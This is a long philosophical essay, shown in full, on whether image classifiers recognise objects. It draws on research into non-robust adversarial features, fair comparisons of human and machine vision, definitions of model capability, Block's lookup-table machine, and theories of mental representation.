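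In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same team discusses a loophole in the definition of a non-robust feature. A visible, informative feature such as furriness becomes non-robust if someone adds a fragile but meaningless term to it, even though the fragile part contributes nothing to sorting animals. If the non-robust features were of this kind, an attack would flip only the meaningless part, and the new network would learn to link furriness with the wrong label and fail the test. The network's success on the shifted version suggests that the fragile features were themselves informative.

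### Taking the fragile features out

The second experiment instead tried to remove the fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues first made a network resistant to small alterations through *adversarial training*, in which a program searches for the most damaging small alteration to each picture and the network learns to label the altered picture correctly. They then used this resistant network to build a new training set. For each original picture, they took another picture at random, adjusted it until the network's last layer of features responded to it almost as it did to the original, and gave it the original's label. In principle, this keeps the features that the resistant network uses and makes all the others useless for predicting the label.

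As a control, they did the same with an ordinary network in place of the resistant one. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. Attack size is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
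| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from the resistant network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network (control) | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the pictures raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%, which suggests that the data, and not just the training method, makes networks vulnerable. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by nearly ten points. Most of that fall probably comes from rebuilding the pictures rather than from losing fragile features, because the control lost more than seven points with its fragile features still in place. The drop from 95.25% to 90.83% under adversarial training is better evidence that fragile features help with ordinary pictures, since both of those networks started from the original photographs.

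### Did the first network leak its answers?

A trained network had agreed with every wrong label in the first experiment. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that the labels therefore leaked information about that network, and that altering the pictures was unnecessary. To show this, he trained a network on CIFAR-10 only briefly, so that it was right about 63% of the time, and had it label all 50,000 training pictures. He discarded the pictures it labelled correctly and trained a new network on the remaining 18,768, all unaltered and wrongly labelled. The new network scored 49.7% on the normal test.

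He obtained an even stranger result when he used a network that could read handwritten digits to label photographs of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A second network, trained only on the clothes with these labels, read handwritten digits with 91.04% accuracy.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that features pass from one network to the next, as they had claimed. The new network can have a different design, so it can't simply be copying the old one's internal settings. They suggest that a half-trained network might associate a green background with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such mislabelled images will also associate green with frogs, and so will label many real frogs correctly.

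The reply works as a defence of the experiment. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, strengthens that defence by constructing alterations that fool one network but not others, and showing that new networks cannot learn useful features from them. So for a new network to learn useful features, it is not enough that the labels match a trained network's output. The altered pictures must also contain something that predicts the label in ordinary photographs. But the team's own example of such a feature is a green background, and the mislabelled-picture experiment does not show that the features belong to the frog.

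Later work has confirmed the main result but narrowed its scope. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. When they used alterations designed not to fool other networks, the scores fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. They conclude that some adversarial examples exploit informative features, while others are blind spots of a single network. After small random changes such as cropping and rotation, about 86% of the blind-spot pictures went back to their original label, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the false one. Engstrom and colleagues had already accepted in 2019 that both types exist.

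The rebuilt pictures have held up less well. In Crawford and colleagues' version, a network trained on them kept only 2.0% accuracy under an attack that left an adversarially trained network with 61.6%. They found that the supposedly robust pictures still contained fragile features, which the second experiment had reduced but not removed.

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* analyses a network with one hidden layer and finds that alterations to even a few pixels can contain enough information about a class for a new network to learn it. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that a network trained in the ordinary way mainly learns the non-robust features when the robust ones appear in fewer places in the data. Both results rest on simplified assumptions, but they make it less surprising that real networks behave this way.

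### Signal, noise or artefact

Many fragile features seem to predict labels in new photographs, but that does not make them properties of frogs or dogs. Buckner argues that the debate needs a third category besides real patterns and noise, the *artefact*, which is a systematic pattern that an instrument and the world produce together. Examples include lens flares and the Doppler shift, which makes a train's horn seem to drop in pitch as it passes, although the horn plays the same note throughout. Because the drop is regular, someone who understands it can use it to work out the train's speed, but others may conclude that the driver has changed the note.

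Buckner also mentions the Gibbs phenomenon. When engineers add smooth waves to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, the total overshoots beside the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but never removes it. The overshoot is a good guide to where the jump is, but not to how strong the signal is there. A network's fragile features might be similar, in that they help predict the label but mislead anyone who takes them for a description of the animal.

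Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, varied how networks learn, which can help show whether a pattern is an artefact of the training method. They built sets of pictures containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them with labels and by three methods that use no labels: matching two versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then measured how well a simple classifier could name the objects from what each network had learned, as a fraction of its score when the network had trained on natural pictures.

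On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 0.791 of that score under every method, while the non-robust features fell to 0.307 under the worst. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest figures were 0.672 for robust features and 0.134 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", useful for one way of learning but of little use for others.

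A defender of reliable cues need not accept that conclusion. You can't work out what is stamped on a coin from its weight, but you can still use weight to sort coins. Likewise, a pattern might help a model label images without helping it fill in hidden patches. Li and colleagues also extracted the features from networks trained with labels, which may have favoured that method. Still, their result shows that the features are less general than the visible ones, which is some reason to suspect an artefact.

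A newer explanation, based on how networks store features, supports the same suspicion. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that networks store more features than they have units, which is called *superposition*. The features have to overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. This interference is normally small, but an attacker can nudge many unrelated features at once so that the effects add up. In toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units, more superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second effect, and only by an indirect measure.

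On their account, networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial pictures because the alterations activate combinations of useful circuits. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) adds that correlations in the data affect which features overlap, which would explain why the same alteration fools different networks. If this is right, at least some fragile patterns are artefacts in Buckner's sense, because they depend on both the photographs and the way networks compress them. These patterns could still be reliable, as the Doppler shift is, though it would be a mistake to call that shift a property of the horn.

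### Grue emeralds

Even a real pattern may not carry over to new cases. Buckner connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman defined *grue* as green before some future time *t* or blue after it. Those emeralds are also grue, so the same evidence fits the claim that all emeralds are grue. But if all emeralds are grue, they will be blue after *t*, not green.

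The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't set it apart from "green". Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue before *t* or green after it) could define green as grue before *t* and bleen afterwards, so for them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. Goodman concluded that we make predictions with "green" only because it is entrenched in our habits.

As with the stars and moons, if two cues always appear together in a classifier's training pictures, nothing in the pictures determines which cue it should follow when they appear apart. People expect it to go by a cow's outline on a beach, but a defender of the grass rule can ask whether that expectation is more than habit.

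W. V. Quine replied to Goodman that the habit is not arbitrary. Some similarities strike us as natural because evolution shaped our senses to respond to the ones that helped our ancestors survive. This gives people some reason to trust their preference for outlines, but it does not show that a network's unfamiliar features are bad. Quine also expected mature sciences to abandon our inborn sense of similarity in favour of whatever made their theories succeed. Buckner asks whether networks might predict how proteins fold so well because they detect features that people cannot grasp, a possibility close to what the philosopher Florian Boge calls the "Actually Smart Hans" problem.

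Quine's answer therefore supports unfamiliar cues only if their record of success is comparable to that of our own cues. Our ancestors presumably had to identify animals in many places, whereas a benchmark tests a cue in one collection of photographs.

### Back to the grass

The defence of fragile features does not automatically extend to the grass rule. It relied on the suspicion that people reject these features only because they cannot see them. People can see grass, but they distrust it as a sign of cows because they know cows can walk off it and other animals can walk onto it.

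The non-robust features in pictures of an animal could be in its fur or in the field behind it. If someone cut out the animals, repeated the mislabelled-picture experiment and got the same result, the features would have to lie within the animals' outlines. A network that used them might then meet the demand for a cue that belongs to the cow, however strange the cue looked to us, but the grass rule never could. So one can consistently accept a faint pattern in a cow's coat as a basis for recognition and reject the grass.

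Someone who thinks only reliability matters has to accept both cues, and must then say where a cue has to be reliable. The definition of a useful feature already includes this choice, because it averages over pictures from a particular source. The background's average is 0.90 on the original benchmark, 0 on the shuffled set and −1 on the swapped set. The outline's average is 0.90 on all three.

A vending machine that accepts anything warm would perfectly sort coins from worthless metal discs if its engineers tested it with coins from their pockets and discs from a cold drawer. Few people would say that it recognises coins. The defender can agree, since the machine would be unreliable in a railway station in January, when coins may be cold. But the defender must then accept that success on a test is not enough and that the cue has to work where people use the machine. A test score is evidence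 of this only if the test resembles that place in the ways that matter.

It also helps to know why a cue works. Coins have a standard weight because the mint makes them that way, so the weight will probably be the same tomorrow. Cows on a particular farm stand on grass because they eat it and the farmer keeps them there, which is also a fairly good reason to expect the pattern to continue. A copyright tag on photographs of horses depends on the habits of whoever supplied the photographs. All three cues could score equally well in a test, and none is reliable everywhere, but the tag is an accident of how the photographs were collected, so there is much less reason to expect the next picture to follow the pattern.

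On a farm where the cows never leave the grass and the camels never leave the sand, the defender can therefore say that the grass rule recognises cows. But they must also accept that the rule would stop recognising cows if the farmer swapped the herds, even though the program had not changed.

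## The view that neither success nor failure counts until the test is fair

People who deny that the grass rule recognises cows can cite its 0% on the swapped set, and people who accept any reliable cue can cite its 95% on the original benchmark. On the third view, neither score is much evidence by itself, because a high score can come from a shortcut and a low score can come from a feature of the test that has little to do with the ability being tested. We should therefore withhold judgement until someone has checked for both.

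Psychologists who study animals learned this partly from experiments on dogs. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes early research on *object permanence*, the ability to keep track of an object that is out of sight. An experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. The dogs did badly at finding the reward, so researchers concluded that dogs lacked object permanence. Later work found that the container distracted the dogs, which tracked it instead of the reward. Several other measures suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

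Voudouris and colleagues see a similar risk with language models, which read text in chunks called tokens. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, which makes a sum like 100100100 + 999999 awkward for a model in a way that it isn't for a person reading digits. Models do much better at arithmetic when researchers reduce this problem. But in the same article, Voudouris and colleagues judge image classifiers more harshly, because their accuracy collapses on imperceptibly altered pictures. They take this to undermine the claim that the classifiers recognise objects as people do.

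Firestone thinks such failures need the same scrutiny as the dogs' did. One person may fear an insect that fascinates another, but nobody concludes that their brains work on different principles. He suggests three rules for finding out whether a difference between people and machines is equally shallow: limit the machine as people are limited, limit people as the machine is limited, or give each a version of the task that suits it. He does not expect any one experiment to follow all three.

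### Giving the machine a human eye

Researchers often describe adversarial alterations as invisible to the human eye, and infer that networks and people process pictures very differently. Firestone objects that this invisibility comes from the limits of eyes and screens, not from how the mind processes a picture. A network receives the exact pixel values from the file, whereas a person looks at a display with eyes that are sharp only at the centre of vision. Some alterations are too small to change any pixel on an ordinary 8-bit display.

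His case study is an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, who put a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for alterations that still fooled them. To make these networks call a cat a dog, an alteration had to add features that also look doglike to people. When people saw the altered pictures briefly, they too became more likely to answer "dog".

The effect on people was small, however. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, note that the flashes lasted about 70 milliseconds and that human accuracy fell by less than 10%, while the networks mislabelled the pictures with high confidence. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later reported a shared influence in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. So weak eyesight probably explains part of the difference. It can't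 explain all of it, because networks also go wrong when an object changes colour or is turned to an unusual angle, and people see those changes clearly.

### Giving people the machine's labels

Other adversarial images don't look like photographs of anything. One consists of black, white and grey bars above a swirling background, and a well-known network labels it "crossword puzzle". No person would volunteer that answer. But the network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, which has no option for something that only looks a bit like a crossword.

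Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, restricted people to a set of labels, as a classifier is restricted. In eight experiments on five sets of adversarial images, people chose between the machine's label and one or more others, and they picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, compares these images to inkblots. An inkblot can look like a duck without anyone thinking it is one, but a network that can only answer with a noun from a list cannot express this difference.

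How much people agreed with the machine depends on how one counts agreement. In the most demanding version, each person saw 48 images and chose one of 48 labels for each. Zhou and Firestone counted a person as agreeing if they matched the machine on two or more images, and also counted half of those who matched it on exactly one. By this measure, 88% of 161 people agreed with the machine in one experiment and 90% of 174 in another.

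Dujmović and colleagues, writing in the journal eLife, worked out what blindfolded people would score. Someone choosing labels at random has about a 26% chance of two or more matches and a 37% chance of exactly one. Adding half of 37 to 26 gives roughly 45%, so nearly half of a blindfolded group would count as agreeing. None of the 335 people who could see the images matched the machine on even half of them. Dujmović and colleagues therefore recalculated the results as the average share of images on which a person and the machine agreed:

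| Images and choice of labels | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels (two experiments) | 10.1%, 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like TV static, 8 labels | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, 9 labels | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Altered photographs, 2 labels | 73.5% | 50% |
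| Altered 3D objects, 2 labels | 59.6% | 50% |

People agreed with the machine's labels more often than chance every time. With 48 labels to choose from, they agreed nearly five times as often as they would have by guessing, which is hard to dismiss, although they still disagreed about nine times in ten. Agreement also varied widely between images. A few, such as one of a chain-link fence, looked like the thing the machine named, while agreement on 21 of the 48 images was at or below chance.

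Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by obvious features such as colour. They took ten of the images and gave 200 people four labels to choose from for each. Half of the people saw the machine's label and three random ones, and chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time. The others saw the machine's label and three that the experimenters had picked because they shared a visible feature with the image. For example, the machine's label for a fluorescent orange curve was "volcano", and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. This group chose the machine's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

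The choice of images also mattered. For the same ten categories, people did much better than chance on the most recognisable images and worse than chance on the least recognisable, though the network was equally confident about both. When Dujmović and colleagues made their own static-like images, people did no better than chance on any of them. The researchers also tested 20 images that fooled at least nine of ten networks. With competing labels to choose from, a person agreed with a network about 10% of the time, while two networks agreed more than 90% of the time.

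By Firestone's second rule, the test with competing labels is arguably fairer, since the network chose "volcano" from a thousand labels that included the lighter and the missile. But the images came from an automatic search for whatever a network would label confidently, and nobody ran a similar search for people. Zhou and Firestone's result still shows that a forced choice explains some of the strangeness of the machine's answers, but it is weak evidence that people and networks see these images in the same way.

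### Giving each its own pictures

Making the conditions equal would sometimes be wrong. Psychologists who compare how different species learn from rewards give rats water, children stickers and adults money, because a rat's response to money would reveal nothing about how it learns.

Firestone applies this to a study in which Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs to smaller and smaller patches. People could recognise an aeroplane from a patch that showed its cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the patch became slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy fell gradually on the same patches. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people, unlike networks, rely on indivisible "atoms" of recognition. But they had found the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues used a network's responses to choose the patches, the network's accuracy dropped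 just as suddenly.

Firestone admits that the network and the people needed different patches because they found different features useful. He considers this difference less important than the supposed one between sudden and gradual failure. That may be right when comparing two kinds of visual system, but the cow question is about which features the model uses. A model following the grass rule could fail just as suddenly when the crop removed the last of the grass.

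### A failure that survives the three rules

Firestone also describes a failure that he thinks unfair testing does not explain. Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks on simple pictures of shapes. The networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but all nine were at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

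None of the three rules helps here. Adding human limits to the networks would be pointless because people do better, and Kim and colleagues had ruled out sharpness of vision as an explanation. People and networks had the same two labels, "same" and "different". The pictures also do not seem to favour people, since ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar tasks. Firestone concludes that these networks lacked the ability, much as Nim Chimpsky lacked grammar even when he could use his hands. He limits this conclusion to the designs that Kim and colleagues tested, and cites another design that could do the task, but inefficiently.

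Buckner gives a reason to distrust the comparison of six examples with a million. He estimates that an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes may get tens of thousands of training examples, if we count every change of angle and the brain's replay of the experience during sleep. People who learn a same-or-different problem from six pictures have likewise spent their lives comparing things. This makes the difference in learning speed less impressive, but it doesn't explain why a network was still close to guessing after a million examples.

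### Two errors about machines and one about people

Buckner objects more broadly to *anthropofabulation*, his word for defining a mental ability by how humans do it while exaggerating how well they do it. Some comparisons of apes and children had this fault. The children sat on a familiar person's lap and interacted with members of their own species, while the chimpanzees faced human strangers from behind Plexiglas. Researchers overlooked the difference because they assumed that human performance could not depend on such support.

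He is also suspicious of the words "real" and "genuine". Some critics say networks do not really learn, because real learning requires being able to demonstrate what one has learned from formal definitions. By that standard, children do not really learn to walk. Whenever a machine passes a test, a critic can raise the standard for the "real" ability. Anyone who says a classifier labels cows but does not *really* recognise them should therefore state in advance what more it would have to do.

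In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (*Computational Linguistics*, March 2026), Millière and Rathkopf name two related errors. One, *auxiliary oversight*, is the assumption that a failure always means the ability is missing. Their examples include a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received no explanation of the task. When Lampinen put a few worked examples before the test sentences, the models did as well as people or better.

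*Mechanistic chauvinism* is the error of dismissing a successful method because people do not use it. Millière and Rathkopf would say that a model can add if it has learned a general procedure that works for new numbers, even if people follow a different one. A model that looked up every answer in a table of memorised sums could not add, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table. For them, competence depends on how general and flexible a method is, whether or not it resembles ours.

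On this view, the faint patterns that networks find in photographs could count as a way of recognising objects, if they hold widely enough. There is little support for counting the grass rule, because it is neither general nor flexible.

### Success when the model tries

If one failure doesn't show that an ability is missing and one success doesn't show that it is present, we need to know what would. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the idea that someone can do a thing if they would succeed on trying. They develop it for language models, with a definition that comes to this:

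*A model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following reliably holds across the test items: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at the task, the model succeeds at the task.*

Background conditions, such as the wording of the instructions, let the definition excuse failures caused by an awkward set-up. The part about what the output was directed at, which Harding and Sharadin call "trying" for short, rules out lucky successes. A language model told to answer "57" to every question will get 23 + 34 right, but it isn't adding. In another example, Kevin seems to distinguish Ming vases from forgeries, but he is only separating vases in good condition from worn ones, and the forgeries in this batch happen to be the worn ones.

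To check whether a model is trying, they suggest changing the input. The output should change when the change matters to the task, and stay the same when it doesn't. A model that is adding should give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if "plus" replaces the plus sign. Their procedure for testing an ability is then as follows:

1. Decide what counts as success and collect many test items.
2. Run the model on them under several sets of background conditions.
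3. Discard every output that fails a test for trying, which the researchers have fixed beforehand.
4. Conclude that the model has the ability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the outputs that remain. Otherwise conclude that it does not.

The grass rule fails at the third step. Replacing a cow with a camel matters to the task, but the rule gives the same answer. Replacing the grass with sand doesn't matter, but the rule gives a different one. The best explanation of its output is that it sorts backgrounds, and this is just as true of its correct answers as of its mistakes. No attempts to tell cows from camels remain, so there is nothing for it to succeed at. (Read very literally, the definition might credit a model that never tries with every ability, since nothing could falsify the conditional. Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar problem, a model that training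 has stopped from ever attempting something harmful.)

Proponents of this view accept that a model or person can have a narrower ability tied to a place of use, in which case only changes that could occur there count. An auctioneer who handles only vases that Kevin has memorised could sensibly employ him to spot forgeries. Similarly, the grass rule could have a narrow ability on a farm where the animals never change places, as the defender of reliable cues also concluded.

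Their test for trying oddly implies that, when a classifier has only two labels, a mistake counts as an attempt only if the classifier also gets the picture with the other animal wrong. Suppose the mixed rule labels a cow on sand "camel". If we replace the cow with a camel, the rule will output "camel" again, because the outline and the background now agree. The output has not changed in response to a change that matters, so the procedure discards the original mistake as a failure to try. The same happens to every mistake the mixed rule makes.

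The mixed rule is therefore right every time its output counts as an attempt, although it is wrong about 40% of the pictures in which animal and background conflict. The share of discarded outputs is more informative. For ordinary pictures, swapping the animal changes the rule's answer 60% of the time, and swapping the background leaves it unchanged 60% of the time. An output counts as an attempt only if both happen, so between 20% and 60% of the rule's outputs on ordinary pictures count. Harding and Sharadin warn against crediting a model with an ability when its attempts cover only a narrow range of items, and they offer their test as one option among several. For classifiers, reporting the success rate without the share of discarded outputs would be misleading.

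### Whether any failure could ever count

That example raises the main worry about withholding the verdict, which is that nobody could ever show that a system lacks an ability if we can always blame its failure on the test. The definition makes this worse in one respect, because it requires success under only *some* set of conditions, and researchers can never try every set. Firestone accepts that Nim might one day learn language through some more accommodating test.

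But a denial can be well supported without being certain. An excuse also implies that performance will improve once someone removes the obstacle. The dogs did better on other tests of object permanence, and the language models did better with worked examples. Von Osten's excuse that Hans was playing the fool gained no such support. Someone who defends a system after a failure should name a particular obstacle and a way to remove it. If removing it makes no difference, the failure becomes stronger evidence that the system lacks the ability.

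Retraining the system is not a fair way to remove an obstacle. Firestone mentions networks that classified a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, until Geirhos and colleagues trained them on pictures in which only shape predicted the label. He infers that the networks could have used shape all along but did not need to. Harding and Sharadin treat a retrained model as a new one, which seems right here, since a person who would speak French if they had taken lessons does not speak French. But Harding and Sharadin add that needing very little retraining is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

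Some of the grass rule's failures are excusable, such as its answer to the empty meadow, for which it has no label. There is no such excuse for its failures on the swapped set, where the animal is in plain view, the correct label is available, and the backgrounds are grass and sand, both common in the training images.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf offer a way to tell the cases apart: whether a demand is a real obstacle for a system depends on whether the failure comes from the parts that explain its success. A nervous student fails because of her nerves, which don't produce her correct answers on a good day. In the grass rule, detecting grass produces all 950 correct labels on the benchmark and every wrong label on the swapped set. No part of the rule responds to the animal, so no fairer test could reveal a hidden ability to recognise cows.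 We can be sure of this only because we made the rule up. To find out whether the same is true of a real network, someone would have to vary the animal and the background separately.

There is a better case for withholding judgement on the mixed rule. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Nanda and colleagues on networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as a clock goes from 12 back to 1. A network could develop a general method for these sums and still do badly on new ones, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered until further training removed them. The mixed rule's response to outlines may be just as good, but overridden by its response to the background. However, the background probably also helps the rule get some answers right, for instance when a cow is half hidden by a fence, so it isn't simply an obstacle like the student's nerves. The test with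 plain grey backgrounds would help to settle how far we should excuse the rule's failures on the swapped set.

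## The view that recognition requires representing the object itself

Suppose a fourth program labelled every photograph correctly, whether the cow stood on grass, on sand or against plain grey. Someone who judges recognition by fair tests would have to say that the program recognises cows. On the last of the four views, whether it does still depends on what happens inside the program, because a correct label counts as recognition only if it comes from a state that is about the cow.

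The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. His target is a version of Alan Turing's test on which a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything a person might type. Block describes a machine that can do this by consulting a list.

### A machine that looks everything up

English has a finite number of words and a typist can type only so many of them in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite too. Imagine that a huge team writes down every one in which the second party's replies make sense. The machine then works as follows:

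1. The person types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The person types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on.

The machine would reply sensibly for the whole hour, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who wrote that pun down. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but we can't judge from them how well he plays chess.

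Block extends the argument to sight by imagining Martians whose eyes send the brain pictures of black and white dots. The number of such pictures is finite, so programmers could list them too. A picture of 100 by 100 dots can take 2^10,000 forms, or about 10^3,010, and in principle someone could label each one correctly. A program that used this list would pass every test. Millière and Rathkopf objected to a table of memorised sums because it leaves some sums out, but that objection doesn't apply to this list, which includes every possible picture.

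The main reply is that no such machine could exist. Block roughly estimates that the conversation machine would need 10^1,500 strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that this doesn't matter, because his opponents were defining intelligence, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. They could amend the definition to require sensible replies without a search that grows exponentially, but they would then be setting a condition on how the machine works, which concedes his point. If the amendment rules out exponential growth altogether, it may also exclude people, since our brains may only postpone that growth for long enough. If postponing it is enough, a compressed version of Block's machine might qualify.

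These answers defend Block's claim about the concept, but the size of the table still matters when testing a real classifier. No computer could store 10^3,010 entries, so a program that gets many new photographs right must be using a method that needs less storage than a lookup table. Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects even the conceptual claim and argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, whatever its internal processes.

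Block does not require a machine to work the way people do. He says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because they process information differently, and his argument doesn't rule out any animal. But he admits that he can't say much about the "richness" that his machine lacks. So his argument doesn't decide the case of the grass rule, which computes its answer from each new picture. To decide that case, we need to know what it takes for a state to be about a cow.

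### Tracking one size through many images

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote that to recognise something is to tell it apart from other things, but responding differently to different things is not enough. Nothing in a response to a cow determines whether we should describe it as a response to the cow, its outline, the grass or the light entering the camera. Recognition can also be mistaken, whereas a response on its own is neither right nor wrong. Adams and Maher's *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* uses Haugeland's work to criticise Tyler Burge, whose book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) proposes a criterion for when a sensory state represents something.

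As you walk round a square table, its image on your retina changes shape. Each image could have come from a table of another shape, and the whole series could have come from a table that changed shape as you walked. Yet you see one square table. A *perceptual constancy* is a capacity to track one size, shape, colour or other property through such changes. The visual system does this automatically, in ways that fit what is usual in our surroundings, where tables rarely change shape. In unusual conditions it can get the cause wrong. Burge concludes that its results can be accurate or inaccurate, and so count as perception, unlike a mere sensory response such as an amoeba's sensitivity to light. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he calls constancies "certainly sufficient" for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary.

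Many animals meet this standard. Frogs snap at small objects close enough to cast a large image on the retina, but usually not at large, distant objects that cast a small one, so they respond to real size. Burge criticises philosophers such as Strawson and Davidson for making perception depend on sophisticated thought, which would exclude young children and most animals.

The standard's implications for classifiers are less clear. Many classifiers give the same label when an animal moves across the picture, comes closer or stands in shadow. This may or may not be constancy, because a program can tolerate a change either by tracking a property through it or by ignoring that property. A program that says "cow" for near and distant cows may have no information about how big they are. The frog does more, because it distinguishes a small, near thing from a large, far one. An equivalent test for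 a classifier would be whether it can tell a toy cow on a lawn from a real cow at the far end of a field when both fill the same part of the picture. For colour, an experimenter could change the light in one set of pictures and the animal's coat in another. Only a program whose answer changed with the coat and not with the light would be tracking colour.

Even passing those tests would not show that a classifier recognises cows. A classifier using the grass rule might track the colour of grass very well through sun and shade, and by Burge's criterion it would then perceive grass. Burge also thinks that perceptual systems represent only a fairly small range of properties, such as shape, brightness and colour, and that representing something as a piano or a teacup takes further capacities. Representing something as a cow presumably does too. So constancy might show that a system perceives something,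 but we would still need to ask what the system represents it as.

Adams and Maher argue that constancy doesn't show that a system represents anything. They compare it with shivering, whose function is to indicate that the body's core is too cold. Shivering can go wrong, since an animal can shiver when it is warm enough, but Burge would not say that it represents anything. The main difference is that shivering concerns the body while a constancy concerns something further away, and Adams and Maher see no reason why distance should turn a response into a representation. They add that a sphere casts the same image from every side, so if perception required constancy, we would perceive cubes but not spheres, which would be odd. This example is weaker than the shivering one, because a sphere's image still changes size as we approach it.

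Adams and Maher also argue that a system represents things in its own right only if it can change its behaviour when it is inaccurate. If Nat says that an open window should be shut, the window is failing to meet a standard, but someone else has to shut it, whereas Nat can shut his own mouth when he tells himself to. Constancy mechanisms are like the window, because they regularly misjudge size in predictable ways and can't correct these errors themselves.

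This standard is much harder for animals to meet. Adams and Maher suggest that vervet monkeys might meet it, because there is some evidence that adults punish infants for false alarm calls and reward correct ones. A frog's size constancy would not meet it by itself. A trained classifier whose settings no longer change would not meet it either, since it is like the window. During training, however, an automatic procedure adjusts the classifier after every error. If a young monkey can meet the standard because its troop corrects it, it is hard to see why a network together with its training procedure could not. The most likely difference is that the monkeys check whether a leopard is actually present, whereas the procedure compares the classifier's answer with a label.

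### Does "cow" mean cow?

Haugeland's point that we can recognise things wrongly creates a problem for the grass rule. Its answer of "cow" to an empty meadow is a mistake if the state behind the answer means *cow*. But perhaps the state means *grass* and we have mistranslated it, in which case it is accurate for the meadow and for every camel on grass.

Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. Under the crude causal theory, the simplest theory of what mental states are about, a state represents cows if and only if cows always cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. Since a small fox can cause this state in Joan, the theory implies that the state means the disjunction *cat or small fox*, so Joan has not made a mistake. Errors are impossible under this theory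 because anything that causes a state becomes part of its meaning.

According to the crude theory, the grass rule's "cow" state means *grass*. But the theory also implies that the shape rule's "cow" state means something like *cow, or camel lying awkwardly behind a fence*. Neither rule would then ever be wrong, even when the shape rule labelled a camel "cow". So we can't use this theory to show that the grass rule represents the wrong thing while the shape rule represents cows.

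One repair is to say that a state means whatever causes it in good conditions. When the animal is in full view, only cows make the shape rule answer "cow", so its state means *cow* and its "cow" answers for half-hidden camels are errors. The grass rule's state still means *grass*, because the rule responds to grass even in better light and with a clearer view. This seems right, but we have to specify which conditions are good without assuming what the state means. If good conditions for spotting cows included cows being on grass and camels on sand, the grass rule's state would mean *cow*.

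Jerry Fodor, who made the disjunction problem famous, proposed *asymmetric dependence*. Suppose a horse on a dark night sometimes makes you think "cow", but only because cows make you think "cow" and the horse looks like one. If cows stopped making you think "cow", the horse would stop too. But if you learned to tell horses from cows at night, cows would still make you think "cow". The horse's effect depends on the cow's and not the other way round, so your thought is about cows and you were wrong about the horse.

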